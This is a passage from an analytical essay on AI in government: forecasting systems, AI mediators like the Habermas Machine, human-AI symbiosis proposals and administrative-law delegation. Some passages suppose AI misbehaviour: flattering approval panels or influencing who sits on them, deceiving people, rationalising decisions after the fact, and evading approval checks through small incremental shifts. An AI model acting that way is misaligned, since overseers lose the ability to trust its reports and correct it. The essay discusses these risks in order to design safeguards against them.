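The bail model learned from many similar cases. Newer AI systems, built on general-purpose language models, read the news and estimate the chance of events that may have few precedents. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable on its benchmark from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. The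 questions included the price of Brent crude and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a financial interest in the matter, disputes the claim of parity. The company objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the benchmark compares the latest AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024, mostly working alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and has planned a new round with human forecasters.

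Another concern is that AI systems might be copying other people's forecasts. The benchmark takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects their collective estimate. Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that none had reliably beaten the price it received, and neither had the superforecasters. If a market already covers a question, a government may gain little by asking an AI system as well. The system would be more useful on questions that no market covers, but a good score on questions with a market price is weak evidence that it can answer questions without one.

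Live contests provide better evidence, because neither side can know the answers in advance. Metaculus, which runs the Cup, also pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team's score rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, when the gap between the teams was too small to distinguish from chance. A team of all 274 AI entrants scored −12.08, so a ministry that bought an average system would get much worse forecasts than the top ten's scores suggest.

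AI forecasts are also cheaper and faster than human ones. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs over $10,000 and takes a week, whereas one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, attributes much of AI's strength to the amount of research it can do. For one question, an AI system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the electoral board's documents. Governments have begun to buy such services. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British company, has done work for the British government.

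The contests mostly test predictions of what will happen, but a minister needs to know what would happen if she adopted a particular policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI still trailed the best human forecasters.

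Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose the health ministry usually sends extra vaccine to provinces where the epidemic is already severe. A forecaster could correctly predict that provinces with extra doses will have more deaths, although the doses save lives. The minister needs a causal forecast, which compares the same province with and without the extra doses. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so it is hard to check how well an AI system makes causal forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers are using a strategy game as a substitute for the real world, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

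The evidence is also mostly about the near future. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, while a pension reform or a new power station has effects over decades. Astral Codex Ten notes that the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so officials who relied on their forecasts to regulate AI might act too late.

Together, the results make a good case for AI advisers that forecast short-term events, particularly because a government can check their forecasts. It can publish each one, record what happened and replace a system that does badly, even if no official understands how the system works. Forecasts about the effects of policies would do most to justify giving AI a larger role, but this check is much weaker for them.

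### The Habermas Machine

A mediator between citizens is harder to assess, because no later event proves it right or wrong. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment, which tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The mediator was called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

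Groups of about five people, who never spoke to one another, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, and a language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model used each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, to select the strongest drafts. The participants ranked these themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner and ranked a set of revised statements. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

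Rankings limit the reward for exaggeration. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later discussion of the design, explains that a system that added up the strength of people's preferences would give more influence to anyone who overstated theirs. With rankings, a person who claims to loathe a draft counts no more than one who mildly dislikes it. People can still misreport their opinions or their order of preference, and the system assumes they do not.

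Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups and making one randomly chosen member of each the mediator. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group liked their statement best. Participants preferred the AI statement to the human one 56% of the time. Outside readers found the AI statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The AI system took seconds to produce a statement, while the human mediators took minutes. The AI's lead was modest, however, and the experiment did not include professional mediators.

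The system also made groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person doing so in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in other groups, whose members read one another's opinions without a mediator.

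The benefit may not depend on AI. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. Having participants write privately and judge a common statement may therefore matter more than who drafts it. If so, the main advantage of an AI mediator would be that a government could afford to run thousands of discussions.

The minority also had some influence on the statements. Its members made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their views a weight of 29%, which rose to 36% after the criticisms. But opinion still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, and the majority grew.

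### From the experiment to public debate

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. It met for an hour a week for three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. A shift of that size could alter government policy, but the participants knew that their answers would not affect it. The assembly also lacked the expert testimony that real assemblies normally provide. Ovadya and colleagues note that the system does not inform participants and would need a separate tool to do so.

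In their 2026 discussion, Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real, and whether trust in the system would survive political opposition. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reviews a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If the sceptics declined to join, an assembly could reach agreement easily but represent the public badly.

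The usefulness of AI mediation in other countries and other kinds of dispute is also uncertain. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), a study of US-based participants, warns that language models may have a Western slant and could worsen disputes between cultures.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas never treated consensus as the target of deliberation, so a system built to maximise it may undermine the process it is supposed to help. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement as well as agreement. The health minister could learn from such a statement that nearly everyone wants nurses vaccinated early and that the real dispute is between older people and the remote province.

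Oversight is harder with larger groups because no official can read thousands of opinions and check that a summary is faithful. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten. The system would write a statement for each group, combine the statements ten at a time, and then combine the ten results. Residents could check their own group's statement and see how it changed at each stage. Nobody has yet shown that the final statement would be substantive.

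Reading and writing still take up participants' time, so *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This could include many more people, but it might lose the main benefit of the original experiment, in which some people changed their own minds after considering a common statement. Agreement between AI representatives would leave the citizens they represent as divided as before.

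### Who chooses the words

A mediator that drafts the statement also has some control over what people agree to. Suppose that older people and residents of the remote province both endorse a statement that "the most vulnerable" should receive the vaccine first. The older people mean those most likely to die of the disease, while the residents mean those who live far from intensive care. Their agreement doesn't settle who gets a dose first, so whoever applies the statement will decide.

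Tessler and colleagues tested for a simpler kind of bias, whether groups tended to move towards the side that the AI system's statements favoured, and found no reliable evidence of it. However, the estimate was in that direction and too imprecise to rule out a small effect. A test of whether statements lean for or against a proposal would also miss an ambiguous word like "vulnerable". People could also vote only for drafts that the system had written, and according to Tessler and colleagues, the original system had no special mechanism to ensure that these covered a range of views, beyond avoiding exact duplicates.

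*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) uses a mathematical model and simulations to show that a slight slant in AI-written messages can grow as people influence one another. It also audits a feature on the social network X that uses an AI model to explain users' posts. On posts about abortion, the explanations favoured the pro-life side, and the researchers traced the slant to one part of the company's instructions to the model. A company or government that controlled an AI mediator could therefore influence a debate by editing a few lines of instructions that the public never sees.

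Human mediators can also slant a statement through their choice of words. In the Habermas Machine experiment, outside readers thought the human mediators' statements were more likely than the AI's to express the writer's own opinion. An AI mediator may therefore be fairer in a single discussion. But an AI system's slant would affect every group that used it, rather than the one group a human mediator works with, and the errors would not cancel out.

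The objection therefore justifies limiting a mediator's control over the wording, but it does not rule out using one. Participants could add their own drafts, and several independently built systems could propose alternatives. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people what the system predicts about their preferences so that they can correct it. A government could also use Pol.is, an online platform where citizens submit short statements and vote on one another's. Software then groups people by how they voted and shows where they agree and differ, but citizens write the statements themselves. A mediator also has less power if its statement is only a proposal, as Tessler and colleagues intend, because an elected body can then reject it or ask what "vulnerable" means.

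### Designing a rule that people vote for

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an AI system could design a rule for sharing money that people would vote for. Four players took part in an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same smaller amount, except in the equal version, where all four received 10. Players chose how much to put in a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

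The difficulty is that a rule affects how much people contribute. If everyone gets an equal share of the fund, a player who puts in one coin gets only 0.4 back, so it pays to contribute nothing and live off the others. Suppose that the richest player contributes 5 of her 10 coins and the others, with 2 coins each, contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three familiar rules divide it very differently:

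| Rule | Richest player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The last rule rewards poorer players for giving what they can, but the richest player loses half of what she contributes and may stop investing, which would leave less for everyone.

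Koster and colleagues first recorded how people played and trained simulated players to imitate them. An AI system then tried out rules on the simulated players and learned which ones won their votes. The researchers tested its rule on new people, added the results to their data and repeated the process. The rule it learned favoured poorer players and was close to the last one in the table, except that players received almost nothing unless they contributed about half their coins.

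New players tried the AI system's rule and a rival before voting on which to use in a final paid game. The AI rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares and 60.8% against payment based on how many coins each player contributed. Against payment based on the share of their own coins that players contributed, it won 54.5% overall, but there was no reliable difference when the starting coins were most unequal. It also won 63.3% of votes against human referees, who had about an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote they received.

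The result also depended on a realistic model of the players. When Koster and colleagues trained a system on simulated players who cared only about their earnings, it gave most of the money to the poorer majority under unequal conditions. Real players with the most coins then stopped contributing, and even the poorer players ended up worse off. A government that used AI to design a tax would face the same risk if its model of taxpayers was wrong.

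The game is much simpler than taxation in other ways. The learned rule depends on knowing how many coins each player started with, while real taxpayers can hide their wealth, move abroad or lobby for exemptions. Players could also try both rules within half an hour, whereas voters may wait years to see what a reform does. The system's goal was to win votes, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour a majority at a minority's expense. In the vaccine example, a formula that maximised votes might neglect the remote province because few people live there. Choosing a different goal would mean deciding whose interests count, which the experiment does not address. Koster and colleagues say that their results do not support "AI government" and that elected representatives should remain in charge of implementing policies.

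Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States replaced its formula for allocating donated kidneys after complaints that it might discriminate against older people and neglect medical urgency. Patients, doctors and other advocates argued over the trade-offs, and the new formula weighed ten variables. The process took 20 years. With such a method, an AI system could generate and test candidate formulas much faster, but someone would still have to tell it how many years of life for one patient outweigh another patient's urgent need.

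## Proposals for human-AI symbiosis

Some writers want a closer relationship between people and AI than a contract or a public office would provide. They think people and AI should develop together as a joint system, and that the whole system needs aligning, not just the AI model. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review, traces the idea to the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined the computer as a colleague in thinking. It contrasts him with Ben Shneiderman, who wants computers to be reliable "supertools". Recent proposals go further than Licklider's by treating symbiosis as protection against systems more capable than people.

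It is easy to accept that tests of a model alone can miss problems. In the vaccine example, the model could make accurate estimates from the data it receives and still cause harm if the ministry sent it only city hospital records, which would hardly cover the remote province. But a government can test the ministry, the data and the model together without merging people and AI. Advocates of symbiosis also make a stronger claim, that mutual dependence would make the joint system stable and keep people in it.

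### Five long-run arrangements

The most ambitious version is *Why Humans and AI Must Co-evolve into a Single Organism*, an essay by a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety. It has no peer review behind it, and the forum rejected it automatically under a rule against work that relies on language models. However, it sets out the argument for stability in detail. It assumes that AI will become very capable and that institutions will integrate it deeply, and then compares five arrangements:

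| Arrangement | Position of the AI | What the essay expects |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A rival with its own aims | AI wins, people regain control, or the conflict damages both |
| Slave | A powerful tool under strict control | Organisations that give their systems more initiative outcompete the rest |
| Isolated Mind | A confined system that can only advise | Strict isolation makes it less useful; under looser isolation, people carry out its advice anyway |
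| God | The main planner and controller | It may last, but people lose their leverage |
| Partner | A part of human institutions that depends on them | It lasts, because neither side can do without the other |

The essay argues that the Slave and Isolated Mind arrangements fail because competition pushes organisations to loosen control. It rejects God because people no longer matter in that arrangement, although it concedes that God could be stable from the AI's side. The essay therefore concludes that Partner is the only stable arrangement that includes people, which is a weaker claim than saying it is the only stable one.

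Several proposed mechanisms would keep people and AI dependent on each other. No single model or organisation could move money or launch weapons without cryptographic approval from several human-supervised systems that run different software. AI systems would need regular feedback from a varied group of people with veto power to succeed in training. Competing suppliers would prevent one company's AI from running everything. Institutions would audit the combined behaviour of people and AI, protect whistle-blowers and let officials accept, change or reject an AI system's proposals.

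However, the competition that undermines Slave would also undermine Partner. Suppose one country requires three human-supervised systems to approve every large shipment of medical supplies, while a rival lets a single AI system act at once. If speed brings an advantage, the first country will be tempted to drop the approvals. The essay's answer is that people must build the safeguards early and defend them. But people who could defend shared control against competition might also be able to defend strict control. Partner could plausibly be easier to defend because it sacrifices less of AI's usefulness, but the essay does not estimate how much either arrangement would sacrifice.

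The list of alternatives is also incomplete. People could decline to build the most capable systems or integrate them slowly, but the essay excludes these options by assuming deep integration. Salib and Goldstein propose another arrangement, neither slavery nor a merger, in which AI systems remain separate from people and trade with them.

Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a short 2026 workshop paper, describes three scenarios rather than the essay's five arrangements. One AI system or its owner might dominate, a few states or companies might compete using their own AI systems, or AI systems, people and firms might form an interdependent ecosystem. The second scenario has no clear counterpart in the essay, although it resembles the present AI industry. Inoue favours the ecosystem and considers it robust, because a general collapse would threaten the AI systems' own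 goals. But it could fail if its members chased short-term gains, exhausted shared resources or spread one another's errors. Inoue calls the scenarios thought experiments that nobody can validate empirically, which is also true of the essay's five arrangements.

### Values that people and AI shape together

In the 2025 preprint *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues in Beijing doubt that people can permanently impose their values on a superintelligence. They propose that people and AI develop shared values, an approach they call co-alignment.

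External oversight and an internal mechanism would work together. For oversight, automated tools would find where an AI system's values differ from people's and explain why, and people would make the final decision. For the internal mechanism, engineers would give the system a sense of self, an ability to infer what others think and feel, and empathy, so that it cared about the effects of its actions. This is modelled on the evolution of morality in mammals, in which care for offspring gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. Zeng and colleagues argue that this work must start while people can still control AI, much as adults teach a child.

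Institutions would adjust their safeguards as AI systems developed and would take on obligations to those systems. Members of the group published principles in the journal *AI and Ethics* under which people would respect the privacy of advanced AI and adapt their laws, while the AI would accept constraints and ensure safety.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a system that understands people's minds can also deceive them more effectively. They cite two earlier studies in which members of the group explored how to make experimental agents empathise with others and put others' interests first. These studies are a start, but they do not show that empathy would persist in a system far more capable than people.

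A further problem is that people's values are supposed to change too. Suppose 60% of citizens want older people to get the vaccine first, while the AI adviser favours nurses. A year later, 60% of citizens favour nurses. Most citizens now agree with the adviser, but this does not show whether they learned something or the adviser manipulated them. Leaving the final decision to people offers limited protection, because the officials who make it have heard the same advice. A tool that measures the distance between human and AI values would record success in either case. Co-alignment therefore needs some independent way to tell learning from manipulation. Zeng and colleagues themselves say that nothing guarantees harmony with superintelligence, and that failure on either side would mean failure overall.

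### A mathematical model of coexistence

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, also a preprint, Chakraborty (2026) tries to specify when people and AI could coexist stably. The theory draws on the ecological idea that species cooperate reliably only under certain conditions, such as mutual benefit and penalties for exploitation. People would get help with memory, prediction and physical work, and AI systems would get data, energy, maintenance and legal permission to operate.

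The model describes society with a list of numbers, x, covering such things as people's material security, trust and the development of AI systems. They change according to the equation

x′ = b − Ax − νx³

where x′ is the rate of change, b is outside support and the last term prevents runaway growth. A is the damping in the system minus the strength with which people and AI reinforce each other. Governance adds to the damping. Chakraborty proves that if damping outweighs reinforcement throughout the system, there is only one resting point and society reaches it from any start.

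A one-variable version with b = 0 and ν = 1 shows why. If damping exceeds reinforcement by 1, then x′ = −x − x³, and x always returns to 0. If reinforcement exceeds damping by 1, then x′ = x − x³, and x settles at 1 if it began above 0 and at −1 if it began below. A single outcome is therefore easier to guarantee with stronger governance and harder with closer mutual reinforcement, which is a difficulty for the view that deeper integration brings stability.

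The theorem is also weaker than it seems. Chakraborty defines a "coexistence equilibrium" as any resting point, which could include one where people are badly off. The equation also assumes that society always moves towards a higher coexistence score, which rewards safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and bounded AI development, and penalises conflict. An AI system that deceived people for its own ends would not fit this assumption. Chakraborty accepts that the model leaves out complex strategic behaviour and hidden information, but these are the main reasons to worry about a more capable AI partner.

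A simpler simulation tracked human welfare, AI development, governance and conflict from 1,225 starting points. It ended in coexistence from 52.5% of them, in domination by AI from 40.5% and in stagnation with little benefit from 7.0%. These percentages depend on the range of starting points Chakraborty chose, so they are not probabilities. Although the model favours cooperation, it usually ended in domination when AI was highly developed at the start, so symbiosis was least reliable when the capability gap was already wide. The different endings also show that the simulated society did not meet the theorem's condition, under which every starting point would have led to the same outcome.

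Chakraborty then compared levels of governance using a coexistence index, on which higher is better. The index was 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.320 with none, and 0.352 with excessive governance. AI dominated without governance but not with excessive governance. The score for excessive governance is low partly because the index counts AI's own development as a benefit. A government that valued AI only for what it did for people might judge strict control less harshly. Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of the model's consistency, not as measurements of real societies.

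Chakraborty's practical proposals include polycentric governance, which distributes oversight among developers, the organisations that use AI, regulators, courts and the public. AI systems would work within approved areas and prefer actions that people could reverse, while people kept authority over goals and exceptions. This is sensible advice, but the simulation provides no evidence for distributing oversight. It represents governance as a single number, so it cannot compare distributed oversight with a single strong regulator.

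### Corporations and democracies as superintelligence

Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a November 2025 talk by Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research. Weyl said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which all do things that no individual could do alone. He thinks AI should extend such human relationships. He argued that digital systems become dangerous when people separate them from human life, because they then lack the feedback they need for homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps itself in balance.

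Institutions would therefore build AI into ordinary work and public participation. Weyl's example from industry is Kaizen, a Japanese approach in which factories gave workers selected information about the whole production process so they could improve their own part. In politics, he points to Taiwan's use of Pol.is, which shows opposing groups where they agree. Such tools create common knowledge, meaning that people know something and also know that everyone else knows it.

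These examples show how feedback can improve institutions made of people, but a corporation stops working if every employee leaves, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might carry on. Feedback can also stabilise a harmful institution. A tobacco company can respond closely to its sales figures and its staff while its customers die of lung cancer. Still, governments would have to do less under Weyl's proposal than under the others, since it requires neither legal rights nor a public office for AI.

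### Cells, mitochondria and brains

The LessWrong essay bases much of its confidence on biology. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside animal cells, descend from free-living bacteria that merged with another microbe, and neither partner can now live without the other. The essay claims that only relationships of this kind have lasted. It also compares AI to the brain, which coordinates the body's cells and, according to the essay, survives only if its signals are compatible with the cells' needs.

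Many species help each other while living separately, and hostile relationships can last too, which contradicts the claim that only mergers last. In the invited and refereed article *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026) discusses cancers that spread between dogs or between Tasmanian devils. The tumour cells came from the animals' own bodies but became separate lineages that have persisted for many generations at their hosts' expense. AI also comes from within human society, but this origin does not ensure that it will remain a partner.

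The comparison with mitochondria also breaks down over reproduction. A cell and its mitochondria reproduce together, so natural selection can favour whatever helps the pair. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that people and AI would have to reproduce as a unit to become a single evolutionary individual. At present they do not, because companies retrain and replace AI systems independently of human reproduction. Rainey describes one way this could change, in which children would receive AI devices with algorithms copied from their parents' devices. Even then, *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) suggests that the result might need further organisation before it counted as one mind.

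The brain is an even poorer guide. The cells in a body are close relatives, so they share an evolutionary interest in its reproduction. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, a review, distinguishes unions between relatives from unions between unrelated partners, and people and AI would be unrelated. A healthy body also routinely kills cells it no longer needs, and nobody should want to live in a state that treated its citizens this way, however stable it might be.

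The analogy with mitochondria would be alarming if it held, because mitochondria lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Rainey warns that people could likewise become essential but subordinate. The same could happen in institutions. If a company's AI system held all its routines and knowledge, the company could copy that system to new branches, and competition might favour companies that kept only the staff who complied with the system.

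*Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a possible future in which people supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information. Michael Hochberg, who developed the idea with Rainey, says this would not necessarily be threatening from an evolutionary perspective, because many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy. Evolution does not support the LessWrong essay's promise that people will remain meaningful agents, since a merger can succeed even when one partner loses its independence.

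### What keeps the stronger partner dependent

Like trade, mutual dependence protects people only while AI needs them. Chakraborty expects people to supply data, energy and maintenance, but a sufficiently capable system might eventually provide these itself. The LessWrong essay suggests that AI systems could come to rely on decades of private data from particular people. But once a system has learned from that data, it needs those people only for whatever they can still add.

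If training made human approval a condition of success, the system might depend on humans for longer, but it would also have a reason to control that approval. It could win over a panel of citizens by doing good work, by flattering them, or by influencing who sat on the panel.

Legal permission and cryptographic approvals are different, because people could keep requiring them however capable AI became. But they are external constraints, so this part of symbiosis works only if people can enforce such constraints on a far more capable system.

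*Eigenism* (2026), a preprint on ethics, proposes a bond between humans and AI based on partial identity rather than need. An AI system that shared a long private history with a person, including values and projects found nowhere else, would regard that person as partly continuous with itself and protect them out of self-interest. The bond is meant to last even when AI is strong enough to leave, and it might survive a widening capability gap if anyone could build it. In government, however, it would create a conflict of interest. Citizens need impartiality from a public adviser, but *Eigenism* treats impartiality without personal ties as a lack of commitment. An adviser that identified with the health minister would have a reason to protect her career when it should be telling her that her plan is failing.

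The empathy that Zeng and colleagues hope for would not depend on the AI needing people either. A system that truly cared about people would protect them even if they had nothing to offer it. But people would then be safe because the system was aligned, and mutual dependence would add little to their safety.

### Evidence from practice

None of the four proposals includes a test of its stability claim in a working institution. The closest evidence concerns people who use AI for particular tasks. *Position* (2026), a preprint about AI as an extension of the human mind, cites studies in which carefully designed collaboration outperformed both unstructured use of AI and full automation. The advantage depended on how well the person's and the AI's abilities complemented each other, and the person may have less to contribute as AI improves. Good performance on a task also does not show that the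 partnership will remain safe.

A government could at least measure how much an AI adviser depends on its human partners. It could compare the adviser's performance with and without them, and repeat the comparison whenever it adopted a new model. Suppose that removing the health ministry's analysts made one model's vaccine forecasts 20% less accurate but its successor's only 2% less accurate. The ministry could take this as a warning that the system was ceasing to depend on people, though it would not show that the new model was dangerous.

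These writers also describe institutions that are less radical than their language. In the LessWrong essay, officials can reject an AI system's proposals. Zeng and colleagues reserve the final decision for people, and Chakraborty keeps AI within approved areas. In practice, these systems would be advisers or delegates with limited mandates. A government could appoint them and distribute oversight of them without accepting that people and AI are becoming a single organism.

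## Delegation under a limited mandate

Legislatures already give power to bodies that know more than they do. A medicines regulator decides which drugs are safe enough to sell, although few of the legislators who created it could check its chemistry. They also can't be sure that it will keep to its purpose, because an agency may come to serve its own staff or the industry it regulates. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that AI systems with governing authority raise the same two problems, and that administrative law, the law that controls agencies, offers useful ways to handle them. He asks for much less than the advocates of symbiosis do. An AI system would get a defined task, a written purpose and procedures to follow. Caputo writes about using AI to govern AI, but most of his argument would also apply to a system that allocates vaccines.

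### How the law controls expert agencies

Caputo argues that a legislature loses the benefit of its experts if it interferes with every technical decision, but if it never interferes, the experts may pursue their own aims. He thinks it is often right to rely on experts anyway, since the US Congress could not do all its agencies' work without ceasing to be a representative body. But American judges keep revising how much freedom agencies should have. For 40 years courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law about its own powers. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended that practice, which by Caputo's account had given agencies too much autonomy and too little oversight.

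Since a 1928 case about tariffs, Congress has had to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide anyone to whom it delegates power. The vaccine law described earlier does this by requiring the system to minimise deaths and give no region less than 80% of its share. American courts might also accept a law that told the system to allocate doses "in the public interest", because they have accepted wording that loose for human agencies. But it would be a poor mandate for an AI system. Officials interpret vague words using an understanding of their society that legislators largely share, and nobody can assume that an AI model shares it too.

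Congress must be especially explicit about what it is delegating on "major questions" of great political or economic importance. Caputo suggests that a government might also reserve some matters for people. His examples are critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI. Because human lives are at stake, people would either design the rules or closely direct the AI that did. Vaccine allocation also affects human lives, so the same reasoning would exclude AI from much of a health ministry's work. It might be more practical for people to choose the goal, such as saving lives or years of life, and for AI to do the weekly calculations that follow from it.

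Judges rarely know enough to tell whether an agency's technical decision is correct, but they can examine how the agency reached it. In "hard look" review, a court asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave reasons that connect the evidence to its choice. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court overturned the repeal of a car safety rule, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The justices did not have to estimate how many lives airbags would save. A court could likewise reject an AI system's vaccine allocation because the system had left a plan for the remote province out of its comparison.

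The reasons must also be the ones that led to the decision. A court will not accept a justification the agency's lawyers invent afterwards. This rule is harder to enforce against a language model, which can write a plausible rationale for a result it reached in some other way. Caputo hopes for help from interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, and from monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He thinks these techniques could eventually give courts more assurance than they get from human officials.

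An auditor can also test an AI system in a way that would be impossible with a person, by rerunning the same decision with one fact changed. Suppose the system's stated reason for sending extra doses to a province is that many older people live there. If the allocation stays the same when the auditor reruns the decision with a younger population, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

Before an American agency makes a new rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and invite comments. Caputo values this "notice and comment" process partly because it makes the result more legitimate and partly because people affected by a decision often know things that experts do not. A nurse in the remote province may know that the ferry carrying the vaccine does not run in winter. Caputo would require an AI system to take such comments into account and respond to them. A system could read 100,000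 comments in an afternoon, but a polite reply to each would be little evidence that it had taken them into account. Auditors could test this by removing a group of comments and seeing whether the proposed rule changed.

### Three tasks inside AI companies

Caputo applies these ideas to three tasks that AI companies already perform. One is setting the thresholds at which an AI system needs a comprehensive risk evaluation. This requires knowing what systems can do and how harm might arise in fields from biology to cybersecurity. He suggests that a company could delegate much of the research and drafting to AI if it gave clear guidance and required a set procedure, while an accountable person might still accept or reject the proposed threshold. The AI system would then be an adviser rather than a delegate, as it must be if people should reserve decisions about critical risk thresholds for themselves.

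Another task is to direct red-teaming, in which testers attack their own company's system to find its weaknesses. Testers are scarce, and an AI system might be better than a manager at predicting where they would find the most serious problems. Caputo would require the system to explain its choices and a person to approve any large shift of resources. But a series of small shifts could avoid that check. If the system cut the share of testers' time spent on cyberattacks by two percentage points each month, that share would fall from 40% to 16% in a year without any single large shift. A company would also need to limit the total change since a person last approved the plan.

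The remaining task is sharing out computing power, which software already does. Products such as ChatGPT contain "routers" that decide how much to spend on a user's request. Caputo thinks access to computing power might one day become an essential part of life. Agencies have to follow procedural rules when they distribute essential benefits, so companies or governments might have to adopt similar rules for computing power, perhaps with rights that users could enforce. If a router cut someone's access, that person could then demand a reason and challenge it. Administrative law would mainly protect the people subject to the software's decisions.

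An AI system that handles thresholds and red-teaming may be deciding how closely people will examine it or its successor, a conflict of interest that most agencies do not face. A company could reduce this conflict by using another developer's model for the work, although models trained on similar data might share the same blind spots.

### Letting the public write an AI's principles

Notice and comment lets people respond to a rule that someone else has drafted. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) argues that citizens should help write the principles that shape an AI model. It builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, in which the company writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and training rewards answers that follow them and penalises answers that do not.

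Abiri sees two obstacles to the legitimacy of AI authority. One is opacity, since people cannot judge or contest a decision if they cannot find out how the system made it. The other is that an AI system works from statistical patterns and does not belong to any political community whose members argue with one another and share a way of life. Anthropic's constitution partly helps with opacity, because anyone can read and criticise its principles. But it does little to explain a particular decision, and because a private company wrote it, the public is in effect being asked to trust that company with political choices.

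Under Abiri's proposal, each jurisdiction would produce a constitution through citizens' assemblies, public hearings and online consultations. The law would require or strongly encourage developers to use it in training every frontier model that operates there, whether a government or a private company ran the model. Abiri also proposes AI courts. Disputes over the constitution's meaning would certainly arise, because a phrase like "the most vulnerable" would be as ambiguous there as in a mediator's statement.

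Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment and says it assumes that AI will transform power relationships and that Constitutional AI works as its developers claim. The proposal depends heavily on the second assumption, because public drafting can make a model's principles more acceptable but cannot make the model follow them. Public drafting also does not make a vaccine delegate's individual decisions easier to explain.

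The requirement could be difficult to enforce outside the largest markets. A developer might train a separate model for the United States or the European Union, but stop selling in a country of ten million people that demanded its own constitution. Such a country could write a common constitution with others, though it would lose some of the local character that Abiri thinks makes authority legitimate. It could also put its own principles in the mandate for each public task, which would bind the system in government without affecting how companies train models for everyone else.

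### When a delegate does better than an adviser

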